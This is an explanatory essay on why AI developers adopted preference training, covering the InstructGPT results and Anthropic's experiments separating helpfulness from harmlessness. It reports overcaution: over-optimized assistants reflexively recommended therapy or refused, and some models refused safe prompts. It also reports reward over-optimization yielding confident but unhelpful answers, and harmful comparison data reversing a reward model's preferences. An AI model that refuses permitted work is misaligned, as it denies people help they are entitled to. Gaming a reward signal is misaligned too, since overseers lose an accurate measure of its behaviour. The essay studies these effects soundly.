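# Why AI developers adopted preference training: helpfulness gains or harm reduction

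## What preference training is and what would explain its adoption

Preference training adjusts a language model toward the answers that people choose when they compare its outputs. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers tested RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and began applying it to text in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions, and then to make ChatGPT. By late 2023, preference training was part of the "table stakes" for releasing a good model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

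Many of the people who developed preference training worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The method makes a model better at answering requests, and trainers can also use it to make the model avoid toxic output and refuse to help with dangerous acts. Because companies could get both benefits at once, their adoption of the method does not show which one they wanted. If it spread because it improved products, its success is poor evidence that companies will adopt safety methods that do not improve products.

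### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result, a pretrained or "base" model, continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well go on with "What is the capital of Germany?", because questions often come in lists. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base, responded as if someone had asked a question, giving Bush's name and dates in office and then stopping.

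The first fix is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, using example answers that about 40 contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts.

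Some developers stopped there. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. Examples also don't show a model what to avoid. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared models trained on ranked pairs with models trained to imitate examples. The models trained on ranked pairs were much better at telling good answers from bad when quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but the difference was slight when an answer simply passes or fails, as with code that has to run correctly.

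The next step is to collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a person ranks them. The InstructGPT contractors ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

These comparisons train a reward model, which gives an answer a number standing for how much raters would like it. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) It is usually a copy of the language model with the final layer replaced, so that it puts out a single score instead of a next word. For each pair, training lowers this quantity:

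loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Here log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The 0.73 is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater picks the answer scored 1.5. If the scores were reversed, σ(−1) would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would push the two scores strongly toward the right order. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would change neither.

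In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity the algorithm raises is:

score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.1, an answer loses about 0.46 points if the new model is 100 times more likely to give it than the old model is.

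The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates the raters, and only on text resembling what they rated. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the effect of heavy optimization in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized language models against one and checked them with the other. The two sets of scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, so part of the apparent improvement was no longer real. Lambert writes that over-optimized language models can produce long, confident answers that are no more helpful.

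Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. They proved that, under the penalized objective, an answer's reward equals β times the log of the probability ratio above, apart from a term that cancels in any comparison. Developers can therefore put that quantity into the loss in place of the two scores and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning.

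Preference training is now one of several training stages. In 2026, developers also use large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The question of why they adopted preference training therefore mainly concerns 2022 and 2023, when it was the new addition and companies were still deciding whether they needed it.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

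Askell and colleagues proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and the InstructGPT team adopted the same three terms. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, is concise, and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty and does not mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one is neither offensive nor discriminatory, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Researchers use somewhat narrower definitions when they measure these qualities. They measure helpfulness by how well raters or users think an answer does what the user asked, and harmlessness by how far a model avoids producing toxic output or assisting harmful acts.

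A model that makes up fewer facts is both more useful to the person asking and less likely to do harm, so an improvement in honesty does not show which benefit companies wanted.

Askell and colleagues raise the objection that helpfulness and harmlessness are not separate criteria. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and withholding a benefit always harms that person, then each criterion includes the other. They keep both words because active harm is easier to recognize when it has its own name. But the criteria reduce to each other only when one person's interests are at stake. If a user wants a bomb and the neighbors do not want to be bombed, redefining the terms does not remove the conflict. This is the case that matters commercially, because the customer is often the user rather than the neighbors.

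The training steps favor neither aim, so what the model becomes depends on which comparisons people collect. Bai and colleagues collected a separate set for each aim, using nearly the same chat interface. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more *harmful* reply, which the researchers then treated as the one to avoid. The initial data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

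The instructions to raters can change even within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Developers can also have aims beyond these two. Lambert notes that the related methods companies use to shape a model's personality can instill any trait, good or bad. So a company's use of RLHF is not by itself evidence that it was trying to reduce harm.

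### Win rates and Elo scores

Most evidence about helpfulness comes as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which raters choose one model's answer over another's. A rate of 50% means that they like the two equally. When researchers compare many models at once they often convert win rates into Elo scores, the rating system familiar from chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, then

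win fraction = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. (Bai and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would give the other model's share with d as defined here.) Elo scores and reward-model scores measure the same thing in different units. One reward-model point equals about 174 Elo points, and with a lead of that size the better answer wins 73% of the time, as in the example above.

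A win rate measures how often a model's answers are preferred, but not by how much, so a model that is slightly better on 60% of prompts beats one that is far better on the other 40%. The ratings are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

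This kind of scoring works less well for harmlessness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of replacing human raters with AI ones, reports the percentage of answers that people considered harmless instead of a win rate, because many pairs of answers were equally safe and raters had no good way to rank them. Bai and colleagues do report Elo scores for harmlessness, but from workers who were trying to provoke the models. A ten-point gain in the win rate for helpfulness is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point gain in the percentage of harmless answers, and comparing the two numbers can't settle which benefit was larger.

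### Three explanations and what they predict

The helpfulness explanation is that preference training spread because it made models more useful, and that it would have spread even if it had not reduced harm. The harm-reduction explanation is that it spread because it made models less harmful, and that it would have spread even with little gain in usefulness. The joint explanation is that both benefits were necessary, because nobody would pay for a useless model and companies could not widely sell a useful one whose outputs embarrassed them.

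The helpfulness and harm-reduction explanations can both be true, since each requires only that its benefit would have been enough on its own. The joint explanation conflicts with both because it requires that neither benefit would have been enough alone. Establishing it therefore takes more than showing that companies liked both benefits.

Explaining the adoption of preference training can mean identifying what its inventors intended, what made buyers pay and rivals copy, or what would have happened if one of the benefits had been missing. These questions can have different answers. A researcher may work on a method out of worry about dangerous AI, and a company may adopt the same method because customers like the answers. Bai and colleagues came close to combining both motives in one argument when they wrote that aligned models are likely to be "more user-friendly and deployable" than raw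 ones. On uptake, Lambert thinks it more likely that industry uses RLHF to win users' interest than to make models safe. He has trained many such models, but his view describes the industry as it is now better than it describes the decisions of 2022.

The explanations above are claims about what would have happened without one of the benefits, which are the hardest kind to test because no one can rerun 2022 with that benefit removed. Researchers can instead train a model on one kind of comparison and leave out the other, or look at the models developers sometimes release that lack one of the benefits. The "alignment tax", meaning any capability lost or expense added through alignment training, is also relevant because what a company gives up for a benefit is some indication of how much it wants that benefit. The table shows what we would expect to find in each case.

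| Kind of evidence | Helpfulness explanation | Harm-reduction explanation | Joint explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Training on helpfulness comparisons alone produces most of the gain in win rate | The clear gain is in harmlessness; imitation of examples does nearly as well on helpfulness | Helpfulness training alone leaves a model easy to misuse; adding harmlessness data fixes this and keeps most of the gain |
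| Costs | Little capability lost, or some gained; developers drop training that costs more | Developers put up with a sizeable loss for the sake of safety | Developers accept a modest loss and work to shrink it |
| Users' choices | Users pick the more useful answer and dislike refusals | Users or corporate customers pick the safer model even when it is less useful | Users pick on usefulness, but harmful output drives customers away |
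| Developers' releases | Preference-trained models with little or no safety training come out and find users | Developers use preference training mainly where safety is a goal, and hold back models without it | Mass-market assistants get both kinds of training; models trained only to be helpful stay in niches |

The most familiar case is a successful commercial assistant trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but it is consistent with every explanation and so is very little help in choosing between them. Cases where a model has only one of the two qualities are more informative. A popular model with preference training and no safety training would count heavily against the joint explanation, at least for the market that model serves. So would a safe but unhelpful model that customers still paid for. The answer may also vary by developer, because a company running a chatbot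 for the general public has more to lose from a screenshot of an offensive reply than a laboratory that publishes a model for programmers to download and modify.

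## The InstructGPT comparison: a small trained model preferred to a large untrained one

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT as the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. In the experiment's best-known result, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The researchers also measured toxicity, bias and made-up facts in the same models, so the experiment shows how much preference training improved helpfulness and reduced harm.

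### Design of the experiment

OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive text. Customers can also try models by hand on a web page called the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues took their customer prompts from the Playground rather than from finished products because it was easier to get consent there. They filtered out near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per customer. About 46% of the prompts asked for text such as stories or advertisements and 11% asked for ideas, while only 3.5% asked the model to sort text into categories.

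The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors wrote 89% of the supervised prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Customers wrote 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of those for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies human-labeled data. OpenAI chose people who were good at spotting sensitive content and who agreed with the researchers' rankings, so these raters were, if anything, more alert to harm than most people.

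The researchers trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with the same reward model. During reinforcement learning they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, which limited the loss of performance on academic benchmarks. They tested the models on 3,196 prompts from nearly 1,800 customers whose prompts they had not used in training. Contractors compared the answers, scored each from 1 to 7, and marked problems such as invented facts or violent content.

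The team compared InstructGPT with four baselines besides plain GPT-3. One was GPT-3 with a "few-shot" prompt, a prefix containing examples of instructions and good responses. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the team used the best one. Another baseline was the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning alone. The last two were copies of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, public collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each.

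### The win rates

The table shows how often raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to each competitor of the same size. Each Elo gap is 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), where p is the win rate.

| InstructGPT against | Win rate | Elo gap | Gap at the edges of the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) | 301 | 263 to 346 |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71% (±4) | 156 | 123 to 191 |
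| Supervised fine-tuning only | 73.4% (±2) | 176 | 159 to 195 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (±4) | 220 | 182 to 263 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (±4) | 230 | 191 to 275 |

The smallest InstructGPT model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all, so the result doesn't mean that the small model knew more. In one published sample, the prompt was a recipe for stuffed zucchini with a request for a shopping list. GPT-3 replied with the next step of the recipe, "Bake, uncovered, at 350° for 20-25 minutes." The large InstructGPT model wrote nearly the same line but followed it with a list of ingredients. In its announcement, OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt.

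Ouyang and colleagues checked two ways the comparison could have been unfair to GPT-3. First, the test prompts came from users of an early InstructGPT model, and such prompts suit InstructGPT. So the team repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed. Second, the raters might have been rewarding habits they had taught the model. The team hired other contractors, who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

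### How much of the gain came from comparisons

InstructGPT leads plain GPT-3 by 301 points. Adding a good prompt prefix to GPT-3, which took a couple of hours to develop, narrows the gap to 156 points, a 48% reduction. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples, narrows it to 176 points, a 41% reduction. By this arithmetic, a bit more than half of the improvement came from the comparisons and reinforcement learning that followed supervised fine-tuning.

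But this arithmetic assumes that Elo gaps add up, and in this experiment they don't do so very well. For example, adding them puts the supervised model 20 points behind GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the supervised model. The margins of error are wide enough to explain this discrepancy.

Margins of error can't explain the results for FLAN. FLAN won 29.8% of its comparisons with the supervised model, which puts it 149 points behind. InstructGPT is 176 points ahead of the supervised model, so it should lead FLAN by 325 points and win 87% of the time. When raters compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78%, a lead of 220 points. Even if we take the values within the margins of error that bring the two leads closest together, the predicted lead is 291 points and the direct result is 263. The pattern is the same for T0, with a predicted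 InstructGPT lead of 351 points and an actual lead of 230.

Elo scores give each model a single overall strength, which is too simple if raters like one model for being brief and another for being thorough. Raters also make mistakes, which lowers the stronger model's win rate in a lopsided contest. For both FLAN and T0, the direct gap is about two-thirds of the sum of the two steps. If the same shrinkage applies between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the steps total about 445 points, not 301, and the supervised step accounts for roughly 270 of them, or 60%. So supervised fine-tuning produced between two-fifths and three-fifths of the improvement, and I would not trust a more exact figure.

 

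The remainder isn't purely the effect of comparisons either. The supervised model learned from only 1,430 customer prompts, while the reward model learned from 26,584. Part of InstructGPT's lead over the supervised model may come from seeing more of what customers ask for, and the experiment included no supervised model with an equal share of customer prompts. The weak results of FLAN and T0 suggest that it matters how closely the training data matches customers' requests. Despite a million training examples each, both did worse than the supervised model and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Ouyang and colleagues point out that academic datasets lean toward tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, against 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

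### Toxicity, bias and made-up facts

To measure toxicity, the team gave each model the beginnings of 5,000 sentences from a public dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the completions with an automatic classifier. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with one to be as biased and offensive as possible. The toxicity rows below are for the largest models. The other rows combine model sizes and come from the results OpenAI published with its announcement.

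| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Answers with made-up facts | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

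Ouyang and colleagues summarize the improvement as about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but it appeared only when the prompt asked for respect. In that condition, the average toxicity score fell by 16%. Without the instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, and human ratings on 1,729 of the prompts showed the same pattern. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT's toxicity score was 40% higher than GPT-3's. Asking for respect hardly changed GPT-3's toxicity, while InstructGPT's rose or fell substantially depending on the instruction, so the reduction looks like a by-product of following instructions.

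Supervised fine-tuning had already achieved nearly all of that reduction. Reinforcement learning lowered the toxicity score only from 0.199 to 0.196 in the respectful condition and raised it in the other two. Human raters judged the supervised model the least toxic but liked its completions least. The researchers suspect that many of those completions were very short or broken.

InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. The team used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. An even split scores 1, an 80/20 split scores 0.72, and a lower score counts as more bias. On the gender pairs, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. With the instruction to be respectful, GPT-3 scored 0.796 and InstructGPT 0.696. The measure is crude because it counts any confident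 choice as bias, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype.

The contractors also checked answers to customers' prompts for sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups and encouragement of abuse. These were too rare in every model's answers to show a significant difference between models. If 1% of GPT-3's answers had been violent and training had halved that, the team would have needed about 4,700 rated answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Customers seldom asked for safe answers. Only 0.4% of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit safety constraint, while 26% contained some other constraint, such as a length limit.

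These results are less surprising because the contractors put helpfulness first when producing the training data. The team also did not train the model to refuse. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave advice, including which parts of the store to target. Ouyang and colleagues call this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. Scale's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022), which summarizes a talk by Long Ouyang, the paper's lead author, also reports progress on helpfulness and truthfulness and a need for more work on harmlessness. The experiment can't show the effect of training on comparisons chosen for harmlessness, which Anthropic tested separately.

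In the final evaluation, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness unless the stakes were low and one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. The 85% win rate therefore measures more than helpfulness. But on most customer prompts neither answer was harmful, so raters chose based on how well each one did the task and whether it was accurate.

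### Truthfulness as usefulness or as safety

InstructGPT's harm reduction looks substantial if truthfulness counts as safety, but very little of it is left if truthfulness counts as usefulness. The paper reports that InstructGPT made up facts at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3, while the announcement's table lists InstructGPT's rate as 17%. Both InstructGPT rates are for "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing an article, in which the answer should contain only information from the prompt.

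InstructGPT's reduction in made-up facts on customers' tasks counts mostly as a gain in usefulness, because the customer is the first person harmed by those errors. Someone who wants an accurate summary has good reason to pay for a model that doesn't add invented details. But when a customer asks for convincing false product reviews, the falsehoods harm other people. InstructGPT's training did nothing to prevent that, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that following instructions better may make it easier to generate misinformation.

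TruthfulQA is harder to classify as a test of helpfulness or of harm. Its questions are meant to elicit common myths, such as the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. A wrong answer is unhelpful and could also injure someone. In the paper's main result, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest version did slightly worse in human ratings than GPT-3 of the same size. The researchers acknowledge that the automatic version of the test overstated their gains.

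Accuracy does not seem to be the main reason raters chose InstructGPT. The supervised model made up facts 8% of the time, against 17% for InstructGPT, and still lost 73% of its comparisons. Its answers may have been too short to contain many errors, since the contractors' example answers to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens. For the zucchini recipe, the contractor's example answer listed only the ingredients, while InstructGPT's list gave amounts that the recipe never mentions, eight zucchini and a pound of beef. A shopper may well prefer the list with quantities, even though the model invented them.

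### Which models OpenAI deployed

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. Besides training the models, it tried to prevent harm by reviewing customers' applications, offering filters for unsafe text and monitoring for misuse. According to a footnote in the announcement, the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in the paper, with the same human feedback data.

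That difference matters a good deal here. The first InstructGPT model, which customers could use from January 2021, had only supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI later disclosed, in an index of its models, that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the main InstructGPT models of 2022, had supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of text: answers written by people, and answers written by earlier models that contractors had scored 7 out of 7. This method uses raters' judgments to select examples, but it has no reward model and no reinforcement learning, and it never shows the model a rejected answer. It lies somewhere between plain imitation and preference training. (Some of the earlier models may have had RLHF, in which case the new ones were partly copying its results.)

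RLHF of the kind described in the paper reached API customers with text-davinci-003 on November 28, 2022, two days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares it with text-davinci-002. Scale had supplied the human feedback and so had an interest in the outcome, but the results were mixed. When the prompt included four examples, the older model correctly classified 91.6% of 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and the new one 87.2%. Without examples, the new model scored more than 30% higher than the old one, and about as well as the old one did with examples. The new model was also much better at rhyme, and its answers were about 65% longer. OpenAI's email to customers, as Scale quotes it, listed the improvements as better writing, more complex instructions and longer texts, none of which concerns harm.

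### What raters' choices show about buyers

The InstructGPT raters were paid to judge answers to other people's prompts, and had to guess what each customer wanted. Customers choose for their own purposes and spend their own money. The best evidence of their preferences comes from before InstructGPT became the default, when they had to choose it over GPT-3. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* reports that about half of the API's traffic was already going through InstructGPT by then, which is strong demand for a pilot product. But according to OpenAI's descriptions of its models, the ones these customers chose were trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the demand shows that customers wanted a model that follows instructions, but not that they wanted RLHF.

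Later usage is harder to interpret because many customers stay with a default. GPT-3 remained available, but OpenAI recommended InstructGPT, according to Tech Brew's *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI's answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation* (2022). In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) stated that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" InstructGPT. OpenAI credited both the models' ability to stay on task and their lower rate of harmful or incorrect output, but gave no figures to separate the two. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, argued that most businesses care mainly about safety and trustworthiness once a model performs well enough. This matches the joint explanation, but Kahn offered no customer data for it. Some customers evidently still wanted plain models, since OpenAI's *GPT-4 API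 general availability* named replacements for both the original GPT-3 models and the InstructGPT models when OpenAI scheduled them for retirement in January 2024.

Buyers also consider price, which raters never saw. At launch InstructGPT cost between $0.0008 and $0.06 per thousand tokens, depending on the model's speed and capability, according to *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. With a 75-fold range in price, a small model that follows instructions well can save buyers money, a benefit its win rate doesn't measure. Few-shot prompting adds to the price because the customer pays for the prompt's tokens with every request. At the top price, a 500-token prefix adds three cents to each call, or $30,000 over a million calls. So although prompting closed about half of the gap in raters' preferences, it was a less attractive substitute commercially.

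Raters' choices reveal least about rare failures. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is offensive enough to end up in a newspaper. A contractor who compares a few hundred answers will probably never see one, and it will have no effect on the win rate. A company that serves a million answers a day will produce a hundred of them. The company might refuse to deploy a model that raters love, and no one could have predicted that from the InstructGPT win rates.

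## Experiments that separate helpfulness from harmlessness

Anthropic kept its helpfulness comparisons separate from its harmlessness comparisons, so its researchers and others who later used the data could train one model on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both, and see which data produced which benefit.

### The two sets of comparisons

Bai and colleagues gathered their data in three batches. The base batch had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, using answers from an early assistant not yet trained with RLHF. For the next batch, a reward model scored several candidate answers, usually 16, and workers saw only high-scoring ones. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for harmlessness. The last batch came from RLHF models that the team retrained about once a week for five weeks, and it contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none for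 harmlessness. In total, there were 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 for harmlessness, so nearly three-quarters of the data concerned helpfulness.

The researchers mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The reply a worker picked became part of the conversation, and the worker then wrote the next message. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to get better as they went on, while harmlessness conversations got worse because workers picked the more harmful reply. This design suited Anthropic's goal of finding out how badly its models could behave, but when the team trained on the results, it found the design less suitable for teaching good behavior.

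### Why a reward model for one aim fails at the other

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training reward models on mixtures of the two kinds of data. The mixtures ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the test for the other.

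A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would pick the right answer half the time, so one that does worse must have learned a pattern that favors the wrong answer. Suppose a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery, and the language model produces one reply with a plan and another that dodges the question. In the harmlessness data, the dodge counts as better. But in the helpfulness data, workers usually rewarded replies that engaged with the request, so a reward model trained on that data gives the plan a higher score. A reward model trained only on harmlessness makes the opposite mistake, favoring a dodge even when someone asks for a recipe.

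*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found the same reversal on public tests. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, using language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test below presents pairs of answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test (share of pairs judged correctly) | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
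|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, better answer should win | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| Dangerous requests, refusal should win | 0.2% | 96% | 42% |
| Unsafe prompts from XSTest, refusal should win | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Safe prompts with alarming words, answer should win | 91% | 6% | 64% |

The models trained on both kinds of data did as well as the helpfulness specialists on ordinary instructions, but they still chose the wrong answer to dangerous requests more than half the time. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the cause in the models' neurons, the individual units in the network. They listed the neurons most active in each specialist on its own data. About half of the neurons on the helpfulness and harmlessness lists were the same, compared with 30% for a random control. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4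 on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons on only one list lowered it by at most 1.2.

The researchers then copied the shared units' activity from each specialist into the mixed models. On harmlessness tests, activity from the two specialists tended to move the results in opposite directions, which suggests that the two aims compete for the same units. The directions showed almost no pattern on helpfulness tests, so the evidence for this mechanism comes only from the harmlessness tests.

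Meta avoided the problem in its Llama 2 chat models by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons, with separate instructions for each goal. The two models could give the same response very different scores. An explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help a car dealer sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 and 0.95.

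Each of Meta's reward models did at least as well as chance on the other's test, because each was also trained on some data of the other kind. On pairs where raters thought one answer was significantly better, the helpfulness model judged 90% of safety comparisons correctly, close to the safety model's 94%. The safety model judged 65% of such helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 81% for the helpfulness model, but only a tenth of its training data came from helpfulness comparisons.

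### Assistants trained on helpfulness alone

Comparing finished assistants matters more than comparing reward models, which are only tools for training them. Bai and colleagues had workers chat with two models at once and choose between their replies. They compared an assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness with one trained only for helpfulness. Both were very helpful, but workers found the helpful-only assistant far easier to provoke into harmful behavior. In a separate test, workers preferred the replies of the assistant trained for both aims to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warn that this may not carry over to real tasks.

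Harmlessness data was therefore needed to improve harmlessness but not helpfulness. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) took three smaller, older language models that had not had extensive safety training and used direct preference optimization to train one version of each on Anthropic's helpfulness data and another on the full dataset. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound alarming.

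| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Both | 61% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Both | 44% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Both | 63% | 26% |

Models trained only for helpfulness almost never refused. Adding harmlessness data produced refusals, but a large share of them were refusals of safe prompts. The refusal counts probably overstate how much the models learned about safety, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". "Sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of the GPT-2 model trained on all the data, and some of those were apologies for not understanding the question.

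Comparisons can also make a model worse if people choose them to favor harmful responses. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a 2026 study of reward models, reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area also reversed its preferences in seven other areas.

### The assistant that recommended therapy

Collecting both kinds of data did not immediately give Anthropic a good assistant. Earlier in the project, many of its RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they would recommend therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness.

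A model can score well on harmlessness more easily than on helpfulness, because it only has to recognize that a request looks harmful and reply with something like "I can't answer that." Helpfulness has no such shortcut, since a good recipe and a good cover letter have little in common. During reinforcement learning, the model's harmlessness scores therefore rose to the top of the range found in the human-rated data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the typical part of their range. The resulting model was very hard to provoke into harmful responses but was not very useful.

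More data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because there is little left to improve if refusal already counts as the least harmful reply. The researchers would have preferred the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". (OpenAI's later safe-completion training has a related aim.) But the researchers' data contained few examples of this, because workers had always continued the conversation from the worse reply. After the opening exchange, the data consisted almost entirely of behavior to avoid.

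Chehbouni and colleagues later read about 4,200 of the replies that the dataset treats as the harmless choice. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had counted as the better reply only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labeled the replies themselves and looked at each conversation once, so other readers might classify some replies differently, but it is hard to imagine enough disagreement to make the dataset acceptable.

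Anthropic responded by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues say this only partially solved the problem, and traces of the old behavior remained in the final models. They planned to collect new harmlessness data in which workers would pick the best available reply, but in early trials some workers had become confused when they had to provoke bad behavior and reward good behavior at the same time.

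### Adding safety data in steps

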